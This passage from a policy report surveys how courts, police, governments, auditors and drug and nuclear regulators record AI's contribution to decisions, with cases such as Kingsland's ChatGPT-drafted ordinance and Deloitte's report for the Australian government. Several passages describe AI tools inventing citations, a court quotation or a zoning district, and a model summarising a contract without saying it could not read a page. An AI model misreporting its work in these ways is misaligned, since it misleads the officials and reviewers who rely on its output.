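Colombia requires judges to tell the parties as well. The rule followed a case in which an appeal judge had used ChatGPT to extend the reasoning in a ruling about the rights of a person with autism. In August 2024 the Constitutional Court set out principles for AI in the courts and directed the judiciary's governing body, the Higher Council of the Judiciary, to issue guidelines. The Council's *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024) binds judges and court staff. They must state clearly how and to what extent they used AI, and where its results appear in the proceedings or the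 decision, so that people can contest those results. They also may not pass off AI-generated text as their own.

This requires more than most journals do, because a losing party could see which paragraph drew on AI. The duty to disclose covers "results" as well as text, so it should include an argument that the judge took from a chatbot and rewrote. That matters because the agreement lets officials use AI to help generate ideas and arguments if they review the output in detail, and to simulate possible decisions in a particular case under stricter transparency rules. But judges are still not supposed to use AI to assess evidence or solve legal problems. The boundary between solving a problem and simulating its solution isn't obvious, and a judge who crosses it has a strong reason not to disclose it.

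### Police reports and the missing first draft

A police report can influence whether prosecutors bring a charge and whether someone goes to prison. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells software called Draft One that turns a camera's audio into a draft report for the officer to edit. The legislator who wrote *SB 524*, a California bill on such software, said police agencies in the state were testing Draft One and largely keeping it secret.

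The bill became law in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 13663 of California's Penal Code. It requires police agencies to have a policy with the following parts:

| Duty | What the agency or officer must do |
|---|---|
| Disclose | Name every AI program used and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence" |
| Sign | The officer verifies that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true |
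| Keep the draft | Retain the AI's first draft for as long as the final report |
| Keep an audit trail | Record who used AI on the report and which recordings it drew on |

AW Attorneys' *SB 524* explains that the law applies when AI drafts a police report's narrative from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, but doesn't cover every use of AI. LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* adds that an AI draft doesn't count as the officer's statement. This is sensible because the officer may have rejected much of it.

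The disclosure sentence is the same whether AI wrote one line or the whole report, so a reader needs the first draft to tell the difference. A July 2025 investigation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that Draft One didn't save that draft. The text disappeared after the officer copied it into a report and closed the window. An Axon product manager had said in a recorded discussion that this was deliberate, because stored drafts would create disclosure problems for Axon's customers and for prosecutors. The Foundation objected that nobody could then distinguish the officer's words from the software's. In Axon's favour, the officer adopts the final report and is responsible for all of it, just as Mercer is responsible for her brief.

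Besides helping to assign responsibility, a record can show where a detail in a report came from. Suppose a camera's microphone picks up an officer shouting "Drop it!", and the final report describes a man holding a knife. If the knife is in the software's first draft, the software inferred it from the sound and the officer left it in. If it isn't, the officer added it from memory or from the video. A defence lawyer would ask different questions in each case. Without the draft, an officer could also blame the software for his own mistake, and nobody could check. Running the software again wouldn't reliably recover the original draft, because the output might be different.

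Even with the draft, a reader can't tell whether the officer compared an unchanged sentence with the video or never read it. The draft could also affect what he remembers of the arrest, and he would still sign the report sincerely. SB 524 doesn't require him to record his own account before he opens the draft.

### What copyright and patent offices ask

Copyright and patent offices have to decide what a person contributed because they grant rights only for human work. Since March 2023, the US Copyright Office has required applicants to disclose AI-generated material unless it is trivial, describe what the person created, and exclude the rest from the claim. For the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Office accepted the text and the arrangement but not the AI-generated images (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined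 to review a ruling that AI can't be an author.

Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, an image made with the AI image generator Midjourney, is a harder case because he put so much work into it. Allen reported entering prompts and revisions at least 624 times before editing the result in Photoshop. The Copyright Office asked him to exclude what Midjourney had generated and rejected his application when he refused. He sued, and in August 2025 he asked a federal court in Colorado to decide the case without a trial, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. The Office asked for the same in its *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

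Allen regards the hundreds of revisions as his way of making the picture. The Office's view is that Allen used the prompts to tell Midjourney what he wanted, but Midjourney determined how the picture would look. If so, a complete log of his prompts would be good evidence of effort but weak evidence of authorship. The Office was open to a claim limited to his own edits, so it was judging each stage separately.

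In November 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) replaced its 2024 guidance on AI-assisted inventions, which had borrowed the "Pannu factors" that courts use to decide whether someone is a joint inventor. Squire Patton Boggs' *New Inventorship Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) explains that, under these factors, the person had to contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or making it work. The contribution also had to be significant compared with the whole invention and go beyond explaining what was already known.

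The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew all of this. The Pannu factors now apply only when several people contributed, and AI counts as a tool. Inventorship depends on conception, so a person must have formed a definite and complete idea of the claimed invention, as Sterne Kessler explain in *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*.

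The new test is simpler to state but not always easier to apply. Suppose a chemist asks a model for a coating that resists salt water, and it names a compound that works. Under the 2024 guidance, the question would have been whether her contribution was significant. Now it is whether she conceived the compound, even though the complete idea first appeared in the model's output. The USPTO has created no special standard for this situation, so existing law applies. Companies therefore need to document what their people contributed, as Morgan Lewis advises in *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025).

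An institution that wants to record judgement can do as these two offices do and ask about something specific, such as an image or a claimed invention, without needing to know what percentage of the whole was human. It can also avoid relying on memory alone. When people dispute who conceived an invention, US courts want evidence beyond the inventor's own testimony, such as a dated notebook. The experiment in which people claimed an AI's ideas as their own a week later suggests that this caution is wise.

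The comparison fails in other respects. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea, not the idea itself. If Mercer took a model's whole argument and wrote it up in her own words, she would own the copyright in her text, and a record built on that test would not show that the argument came from the model, which a provenance record should. The patent test comes closer because it depends on who had the idea, but it leaves out everyone who only checked or approved it. In the Heron example, Okafor corrected two scores and Holt authorised the release, and neither would count as an inventor.

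Both tests also reward originality, which a good decision may not need. A judge can take every argument in a ruling from one side's brief and still decide the case properly if she has weighed those arguments against the other side's. Neither office has any reason to check whether the arguments were weighed in this way.

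## What must governments record when AI helps make a decision or policy?

Most rules on AI in government cover decisions about one person, such as refusing a benefit or a visa. That person can usually appeal, and needs to know what to appeal against. Few of these rules cover how officials write a local law or a spending programme, which may affect thousands of people, so an official can often draft one with a chatbot without recording that they used it.

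### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act sets its main record-keeping duties for "high-risk" systems, including tools that help authorities decide who gets public benefits or assess asylum claims. It divides these duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it, such as a welfare agency that buys one of these tools.

*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. The log must help people spot risks and monitor how the system works. In general, it doesn't have to show who reviewed an output or what that person did with it. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Logs for these systems must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match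 and the people who verified the result.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it, and that the system's design help them stay aware of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for the police and border authorities. These duties concern what people are able to do, so an agency could meet nearly all of them without recording what the overseer thought about a particular case.

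Under *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for providers. But if a claimant's appeal reaches a tribunal after eight months, a benefits agency that kept its logs for only six would no longer have them. The Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, so the agency should arguably keep its logs for as long as an appeal can run.

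The Act's right to an explanation is its closest provision to a requirement to say what people did and what the AI did. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. An agency that kept no case notes could describe its standard procedure but would struggle to describe what happened in that person's case.

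*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together. It proposes that logs also record each point where a person was supposed to check the system, each handover of authority between person and AI, and who was responsible for the final decision. This is one interpretation of Article 12, and the text doesn't clearly require these extra entries. But an investigator would need them to know whether an official had exercised any judgement.

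Agencies have time to prepare. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Type of system | Date the duties apply |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists, such as benefits and asylum | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | 2 August 2028 |
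| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

An agency that starts using a benefits tool in early 2027, and never significantly changes the tool's design, could therefore wait until August 2030 to comply. The amendment didn't postpone the right to an explanation, but that right applies only to systems classified as high-risk. The classification rules don't start until December 2027, so people probably can't use the right before then.

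### When is a human decision really the machine's?

Article 22 of the GDPR already restricts decisions with serious effects that a machine makes alone. An obvious way around this restriction would be to have an official approve whatever the machine suggests. The leading ruling on that problem is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. Lawyers usually call it the SCHUFA case.

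SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which would not fully explain how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued in court that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision. If the court had agreed, the applicant could not have got a full explanation from either company, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain it.

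The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". Article 22 can therefore still apply when a person makes the final decision.

The ruling may matter well beyond credit. According to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*, the city's data protection commissioner sees a similarity between credit scores and AI systems that do preparatory work for other decisions. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the company that produces the score, and not just the lender, must comply with Article 22 if lenders rely heavily on the score. How heavily officials rely on an AI tool is a question of fact that an agency's own records would help to answer.

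Suppose an AI tool recommends refusing 500 benefit claims and officials refuse 495 of them. The officials may have drawn strongly on the tool, or they may have read every file and found that the tool was right 495 times. To tell which, the agency would also need to know what else each official looked at and why they kept or changed the recommendation.

Article 22 doesn't require agencies to record any of this, but the GDPR makes them responsible for demonstrating compliance. In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities ask organisations to record in their data protection impact assessment how much human involvement there is and at what stage. The authorities add that token involvement doesn't count and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. Because an impact assessment describes the process in advance, it can't show what an official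 did in a particular case.

In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that people can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A government agency can't reliably reconstruct these if it has replaced the model and kept no record of the old one.

### Canada's directive

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, written for federal departments, defines an automated decision system as any technology that "assists or replaces" human judgement. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes systems that only support an official who makes the final decision. This avoids much of the argument in the SCHUFA case about whose decision it was.

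The April 2023 version of Canada's directive on automated decision-making required a department to publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a system. The assessment placed the system on one of four levels, based on how serious and lasting its effects could be. Systems at the two lower levels could decide without direct human involvement, but at the two higher levels the process needed specific points where people could intervene, and a person had to make the final decision. The government planned a revised version for late spring 2025, according to GCcollab's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*.

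The 2023 version also required departments to document the decisions of their automated systems and, at higher levels, to explain each refusal to the person concerned. It did not separately require officials to record whether they agreed with the system, or why. A department could therefore keep a full record of the system's recommendation but record only the name of the official who made the decision.

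The difference is clearer in a single case. Suppose an AI tool recommends refusing a disability benefit and an official called Brandt agrees.

| Rule | What the agency has to keep or publish | What it has to write about Brandt's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, once it applies | Automatic logs for at least six months | Nothing explicit, though the claimant can ask what part the AI played |
| GDPR | Evidence of compliance, usually including an impact assessment | Nothing explicit, but the agency may need it to show that Brandt made the decision |
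| Canada's directive, 2023 version | An impact assessment and documentation of the system's decisions | Nothing explicit, though a refusal may need an explanation |

Brandt could supply the missing information with four short entries in the case file: the tool's recommendation, the other evidence he read, his decision and his reason. This would take a few minutes per case, which is a lot for someone who handles thirty a day. The agency could ask for the full note only when the decision goes against the claimant. It should also ask for one in a random sample of approvals, since a tool can wrongly recommend approval too.

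### Kingsland's data centre ordinance

These rules would do little to govern AI in lawmaking. Article 22 concerns decisions about individuals, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include drafting laws. The Government of Canada says in its guidance that systems supporting policy decisions fall outside the directive, but suggests that departments consider following it voluntarily.

For Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), the reporter Steven Hsieh obtained the ChatGPT history of Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in the US state of Georgia. The history contained 1,974 sessions between November 2023 and September 2026, all from a free account.

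In December 2025 Spell wanted rules for data centres because he had heard that one might come to Kingsland. He found regulations that DeKalb, another Georgia county, had been considering, and asked ChatGPT to rewrite them as an ordinance for the city. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute and went on to write and edit most of the document, including its standards for water and noise. The council passed the ordinance by three votes to none in March 2026. One member called it "really good work" and admitted not knowing who had put it together.

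ChatGPT also wrote an anti-discrimination policy for Kingsland from one prompt, according to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), a summary of Hsieh's investigation. The city passed the policy four days later after changing only the contact details. Nobody told the council about the AI before the vote, and Kingsland had no documented policy on using AI.

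By May the city was considering a 90-day suspension to check how the data centre ordinance fitted its zoning rules and whether the city had skipped any steps (News4JAX, *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules*, 2026). *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Spell had not held a public hearing, which state law required. *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (Downing, 2026) reports that the text included a zoning district the city reportedly doesn't have. The city's water superintendent didn't recognise one of the ordinance's fees and called another a mistake. The council later rescinded the ordinance.

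ChatGPT didn't cause the missing hearing, and an official in a hurry could have copied DeKalb's rules by hand and made similar mistakes. Spell told Hsieh that every ordinance gets human review, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written if it needs no editing. The AI Governance Institute treats the shortest sessions, of three minutes or less, as evidence that this review failed, but Spell could have closed the chat and spent an hour reading the draft. The mistakes are stronger evidence, because someone who knew the city's zoning map would probably have noticed a district that wasn't on it.

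A disclosure statement would have told the council that ChatGPT had drafted the ordinance, and members might then have asked more questions. A decision record listing who checked each part would have been more useful, because the council could have seen whether the water superintendent had approved the fees. A provenance record that included DeKalb's text would also show whether the non-existent zoning district came from DeKalb's draft, which would mean the city had failed to adapt it. If not, ChatGPT may have invented the district.

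Hsieh found that few officials voluntarily disclose AI's part in laws they have passed. Some disclosures are accidental. Wilkins mentions Anna Paulina Luna, a member of the US Congress, whose use of Claude on a defence bill came to light because the chatbot's advice ended up in the public record.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Governments also buy policy advice from advisers who may use AI. Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The department published the review in July 2025. Chris Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, then found that it cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

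Deloitte corrected the review, and in October 2025 it agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model, GPT-4o, which the first version had not mentioned. The department said the corrections didn't affect the review's substance or recommendations.

That may well be true, since a recommendation can be sound even if a citation is wrong. But the disclosure didn't let readers trace each finding to its evidence, so a jobseeker who had lost payments under the system had to trust the department. Deloitte also didn't publicly say whether the model had caused the errors. A record of who or what supplied each citation, and who checked it, would have provided both pieces of information. A department can't produce such a record afterwards from a finished PDF, so it needs to ask for one in the contract.

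### What Australia's transparency statements leave out

Australia requires most federal agencies to publish a statement about their use of AI. Under a policy that took effect in September 2024, each agency had to publish its first statement by the end of February 2025 and must review it at least once a year. In the statement, the agency explains why it uses AI, what kinds of work it uses AI for, whether the public deals directly with an AI system, and how it monitors its systems and protects people from harm.

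These statements help journalists and members of parliament learn which agencies use AI in dealing with the public. They also publicly commit each agency to practices that others can hold it to. But they describe only general practice. An agency may truthfully write that its staff normally review all AI output, even if nobody reviewed the AI summary that led it to reject a claim.

Kingsland's council might likewise have learned from such a statement that the city manager used ChatGPT for drafting, but not that ChatGPT had written most of the ordinance in front of them. The use of AI in Deloitte's review would have been even harder to spot, because an agency can only describe a contractor's use of AI if it knows about it. A second version of the Australian policy, in force since December 2025, adds internal registers of some AI uses. A register helps an agency keep track of its systems, but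 it doesn't show what a tool contributed to a particular decision. To record that, the agency would have to attach a short note to the decision and link it to the register.

### Can the public ask for the prompts?

Hsieh's investigation also tested public-records law. He sent more than 150 requests to more than 120 local governments for chatbot transcripts related to lawmaking. Some refused, citing legal privilege, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots of a few chats. Only Kingsland provided a complete chat history.

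In at least some places, governments may have to disclose officials' exchanges with AI. The *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines* warn city staff that anything they type into a generative AI system for work could be subject to a request under California's public records law. In the UK, *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request in 2025 to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, and the answers he received. The release shows that a government department can treat a minister's chats as official information, but it doesn't bind other departments to do the same.

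The right to request a record is of little use if the institution doesn't hold it. Spell's chats were in his own free account, so the city depended on him to export them. He could presumably have deleted some first, and nobody reading the export could easily have known. The AI Act's retention rule has a similar weakness, because it covers only logs under the deployer's control. An agency that wants to keep these records should give staff accounts it manages and tell them to use those accounts for official work.

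There is a fair argument for keeping some chats private. Freedom of information laws often protect early drafts and internal advice so that officials can discuss bad ideas without embarrassment. A chat in which an official tests five options and rejects four looks much like a conversation with a colleague. A chatbot has no career to protect, so publishing its answers won't make them less frank, but the official might become less frank or stop using the managed account.

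### Do AI drafts belong in the file a court reviews?

When someone challenges a federal regulation in the United States, the court reviews the "administrative record", which is broadly the material the agency considered. In *Oceana v. Ross* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that internal deliberative documents are generally not part of this record, because a court should judge the reasons an agency gave and not its private discussions.

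That ruling predates ChatGPT and doesn't mention AI. By its reasoning, an agency would usually leave a chatbot's first draft of a regulation out of the file, just as it would a junior official's. If the agency adopted a false claim from the draft, the court could find that claim in the final text.

An AI summary of evidence is a harder case. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 public comments on a proposed limit for a chemical, and officials read only a model's summary, which omits an objection that forty doctors made. The comments would be in the record, so a court would assume that the agency had considered the objection. Without the summary, a challenger would have great difficulty proving that no official had seen it.

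It would make sense to separate AI output that replaced the evidence from AI output that only helped with the wording. If officials relied on a summary, ranking or estimate, the agency should put it in the official file with the prompt and the model version. The agency could keep drafts and exploratory chats unpublished for a fixed period, so that a judge could inspect them if there were signs of bad faith. The boundary won't always be clear. Kingsland's first draft helped with the wording, but it also determined which fees the city would charge, and the file should include that kind of choice whether a person or an AI made it.

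## What must auditors and safety regulators keep on file?

An auditor has less freedom than a city manager to leave AI drafts and chats out of the file, because someone with no connection to the audit must be able to follow the work from the evidence to the conclusion. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets this requirement for auditors of listed companies. Many other countries use the international standard ISA 230 or their own version of it. Both requirements are older than language models, so regulators must work out how they apply to AI tools that read contracts.

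### The experienced-auditor test

Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, as amended from 15 December 2026, "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" must be able to understand from the file alone the nature, timing, extent and results of the work, the evidence and the conclusions. The auditor must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and the dates of both. The PCAOB modelled its original proposal on a test for US government audits.

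ISA 230 is very similar. HKICPA's *HKSA 230 Audit Documentation*, the Hong Kong version, explicitly adds the "significant professional judgments made in reaching those conclusions". In the UK version, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) defines an experienced auditor as someone inside or outside the firm who has practical audit experience and understands the client's industry. Learnsignal's *ISA 230 Audit Documentation*, a training guide, says the file should also name the preparer and the reviewer, with dates.

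AS 1215 goes further in ways that would suit any record of shared reasoning. Auditors must keep information that contradicts their conclusion on a significant issue, along with records of how they settled differences of opinion. A team member who still disagrees should document the disagreement. The firm must keep the file for seven years. It has 14 days after releasing its report to assemble the final version, down from 45 according to the SEC, the US markets regulator. After that, nobody may delete anything, and anyone who adds a document must give their name, the date and the reason.

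### A file that passes and a file that fails

In this invented case, a company sells lifts under 800 contracts. If a customer can demand a refund, the company may have to delay counting the sale as revenue. An AI tool reads every contract, scores its risk and selects 46 for testing. Mensah does the audit work and Castell reviews it.

| What a stranger needs to know | File A | File B |
|---|---|---|
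| What the tool did | Version 3.1 scored 800 contracts, listed in an appendix, and selected those above 60 points | "AI reviewed all contracts" |
| What a person did | Mensah tested the 46, plus 25 chosen at random from the other 754 | "High-risk items tested" |
| What went wrong | One of the 25 had a refund clause on a scanned page that the tool couldn't read | Nothing recorded |
| What happened next | Mensah found 30 more contracts with scanned pages, read them all and found two more refund clauses | Nothing recorded |
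| Conclusion | The company had booked £140,000 too early and corrected it | "No exceptions" |
| Who and when | Mensah, 12 February; Castell, 19 February | "Reviewed", with Castell's initials |

File A passes because another auditor could repeat the selection, read the same contracts and disagree with Mensah. File B would fail even if no AI had been involved, because it doesn't identify the contracts tested, the tester or the dates. Mensah couldn't fix it by explaining from memory what she had done, because under AS 1215 an oral explanation can clarify other written evidence but isn't enough by itself.

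The random sample is the most useful part of File A because it is the only planned check on the contracts that the tool passed over. It is still a weak check, because even if all 25 sampled contracts had been clean, up to about 11% of the other 754 could have had problems, at 95% confidence.

### What the UK regulator wants on the file

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) divides the record between the audit file and the firm's central files. The audit file should briefly explain what the tool does and why the team considered it suitable. It should also record the tool's version, the data or prompts the team entered, and how the team used the output. The firm can keep the tool's development history, test results and approval centrally, so that each audit team doesn't have to copy them. This guidance isn't binding, and the FRC assesses firms only against the underlying standards.

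In the FRC's example, a tool looks for unusual journal entries (individual postings in a company's accounts), which can be signs of fraud. It flags some entries because their values are unusual for their description and time of day. The auditors find that the values are correct, so the similar entries the tool did *not* flag may be the odd ones. They check those too and find that someone recorded the wrong description but the transactions are genuine. In the file, they record their reasons for concluding that there was no fraud and for thinking the problem is not more widespread, and a log of the tool's output would not include those reasons.

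One gap in the guidance is that a team that runs a tool several times can decide whether to document every run or only the last. Suppose Mensah had tried five thresholds and kept the one that gave her the fewest contracts to test. A file with only the last run would not show the other four.

The other gap concerns tools that don't carry out audit procedures, such as those that write first drafts of working papers. The file may not need to mention them unless an experienced auditor would need to know about them to understand the basis for the audit report or a significant matter. That is reasonable when a tool only tidies prose, but if a drafting tool suggested that the refund clauses were an isolated problem and Mensah agreed, the judgement could appear in the file as hers alone. The FRC's reason for not asking for more is that excessive documentation takes time away from the audit.

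The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers a contract tool much like Mensah's. The auditor records that they used AI, why it was suitable, which contracts it selected, the warning signs in each and the tests that followed. The auditor also considers whether the overall result fits their knowledge of the company and stays alert for signs that the tool has missed something, but nobody has to check how it classified each contract. The guidance doesn't mention checking a random sample of the contracts the tool didn't select, so an auditor could follow its example and still have no direct check for missed contracts on file.

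The FRC is stricter in another example, where a tool summarises the minutes of board meetings. The auditor must also read the minutes, because the fictional firm in the example doubts that current models are reliable enough on their own. The reviewer must be able to spot errors and should know about automation bias. The guidance suggests that a reviewer may form an independent view, such as their own list of risks, to compare with the output.

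The FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI was the first from any audit regulator, according to its *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026). *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* (Barbour, 2026) notes that the guidance was not a response to known failures in audits.

### The American position and the inspection results

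The PCAOB has been slower. Its *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024) reports that some audit firms told staff that whoever uses an AI tool remains responsible for the results and the documentation. The firms also expected supervisors to review AI-assisted work as diligently as any other. These are the firms' own policies, not rules. CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1* says that firms largely believe the existing standards allow AI, but that the PCAOB hasn't formally confirmed this.

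PCAOB board member Christina Ho called for clear guidance on validating models and documenting AI use (Bloomberg Law, *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances*, 2025). The PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* now lists planned staff guidance on auditors' use of "super intelligence", a term US agencies have begun to use for AI. Until that guidance is published, US auditors have the general test in AS 1215 but no equivalent of the FRC's list.

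Evidence on whether firms document AI properly is mostly indirect. The FRC's *Certification of Automated Tools and Techniques* (2025) examined how the six largest UK firms approve their tools. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI's impact on audit quality* (2025) reported that none of the firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. KPMG replied that this effect is "a subjective matter" and that it carefully monitors adoption of its tools. But figures on how often auditors use a tool don't show how often it misleads them.

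Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that US inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. The rates at two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were 34% and 33%. These figures cover many kinds of deficiencies, so they can't show whether AI improved audits or whether firms recorded its use.

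The inspection results may not even show that audits improved, because outside inspection is reliable only if the inspector is independent. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) asks whether the firms got better or a deregulatory SEC made the PCAOB less strict, and concedes that any answer is speculative because the PCAOB's internal processes are not public.

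The accounting firm RSM wants inspectors to concentrate on whether auditors used sound judgement in critical areas, not just on "documentation formalities", according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks*. This makes sense for a missing initial on a routine page, but in AI-assisted work the formalities may be the only evidence that anyone exercised judgement.

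### Who made the entry, and when?

Medicine makers have to document individual measurements as well as conclusions. Inspectors use the acronym ALCOA, which stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains these terms in its 2018 guidance on data integrity.

Suppose a technician weighs a tablet at 10:12 and the balance shows 250.3 milligrams. The entry is attributable if it identifies her, and contemporaneous if she makes it then rather than later from memory. The original is the first record of the weight, so if she writes it on a scrap of paper and types it up later, the scrap is the original. US manufacturing rules also require a second person to review the original laboratory records and sign to confirm the review.

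The relevant US regulation for electronic records is 21 CFR Part 11, which dates from 1997. The system must automatically log the date and time when anyone creates, changes or deletes an entry, and a change must not hide what was there before. Each electronic signature must belong to one individual and show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as authorship, review or approval.

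That last requirement would improve most AI disclosures. If a model drafts a report on why a batch of tablets failed and a chemist corrects two sentences, she can honestly sign as its reviewer but not as its author. Part 11 solves only part of the problem, because it has no signature for the model. If she copied the draft from a chatbot outside the company's system, the log would show only that she entered the text and when. The record would be attributable to her, contemporaneous and quite possibly accurate, but it would not show where the explanation came from.

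### AI in drug and nuclear safety review

In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance for drug companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA asks them to define the question, the model's role and the risk of a wrong answer, then plan, carry out and document tests of whether the model is credible for that purpose. The draft doesn't cover using AI to write a submission, provided this has no effect on patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study. That condition matters because a model writing a safety summary could leave out cases of liver damage, which could affect patient safety.

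The FDA uses AI in its own reviews too. In June 2025 it gave staff a language model called Elsa, which can summarise reports of side effects and help them review plans for clinical trials. The next month, CNN reported that FDA employees said Elsa had cited studies that didn't exist. The agency's commissioner said staff didn't have to use it.

An older FDA regulation, 21 CFR 10.70, provides a good basis for recording AI use. For each significant decision, the agency must keep a file of the responsible staff's recommendations, including important differences of opinion, and authors must sign and date their documents. The regulation doesn't mention AI, so a reviewer could sign an assessment without saying that she had read only Elsa's summary of the case reports.

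An application to build a nuclear reactor can run to thousands of pages, so developers have a strong incentive to automate the paperwork. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced that they would use AI to assemble the engineering and safety reports these applications need, and that people would check the drafts.

US nuclear law makes the applicant responsible for these reports, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Information sent to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must be complete and accurate in all material respects. The NRC's quality assurance rules require inspection and test records to identify the inspector or the person who recorded the data. They also require someone other than the original designer to verify a safety-related design.

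The rules require a different person or group to check the report, but they don't require the checker to use a different tool. If an AI draft gives a cooling pump's flow as 40 litres a second when the engineers calculated 14, a checker who opens the calculation will catch the mistake, but one who asks the same AI whether the report is consistent might miss it.

The NRC's 2023 strategic plan for AI includes a scale of automation from level 0, where there is no AI, to level 4, where a machine decides without human intervention. At level 1, a person decides with a machine's assistance, and at level 3, a machine decides under supervision. The scale describes how a system is meant to be used, so a system labeled level 3 would operate at close to level 4 if a tired supervisor approved everything.

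### What these records add to a disclosure

The table compares the core American rules in these fields with an ordinary AI disclosure in a scientific article.

| Record | Preparer | Separate reviewer | Dates | Outside inspector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company audit | Named | Named | Work, review and later additions | PCAOB |
| Medicine laboratory test | Named | Second person signs | Entered at the time | FDA |
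| Nuclear safety design | Identified through quality records | Someone other than the designer | Usually beside each signature | NRC |
| Typical AI disclosure | The authors as a group | Usually none | Usually none | Usually none |

Castell, the reviewer, can stop a bad conclusion before the firm signs its report, while the PCAOB's inspectors may arrive a year later and see only a selection of audits. But the chance of an inspection gives Castell a reason to read the file. Journal authors, by contrast, know that an editor is unlikely ever to ask for their prompts. AI developers can commission outside audits, but they have more say over what the auditor sees.

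These protections cost money. A second person has to be paid to repeat some of the first person's work, and an inspectorate needs staff and legal powers. A ministry could afford this for the few AI-assisted decisions that might lead to deaths, even if a journal couldn't do so for every article.

### When nobody did the work

All these rules assume that a person did the work and can explain it. In File A, Mensah signed the working paper, though nobody read roughly 700 of the 800 contracts. The PCAOB's *Artificial Intelligence and Cryptocurrency*, a speech about changes in auditing, asks how to keep a "human-in-the-lead" when companies use AI to draft their financial reports, which a signature like Mensah's can't ensure by itself.

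The audit firms reply that the user is responsible and the supervisor reviews as carefully as before. This settles who is to blame, but the same care may not be enough. Reviewers have learned to look for gaps in the notes, which a junior auditor usually leaves when she skips a scanned page. A model may instead write a fluent summary of a contract without mentioning that it couldn't read one of the pages.

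The FRC's better reply is to move some of the scrutiny from the individual audit to the tool. If nobody will check each classification, the firm should test the tool beforehand on varied contracts, including ambiguous ones, and use the results as a guide to how it will perform in real audits. This can work well if the test contracts resemble the real ones. A tool tested only on clean digital files would have passed, then failed on the lift company's scans. The FRC therefore suggests that firms also monitor how a tool performs in use. The largest firms lacked formal measurements of roughly this kind in 2025.

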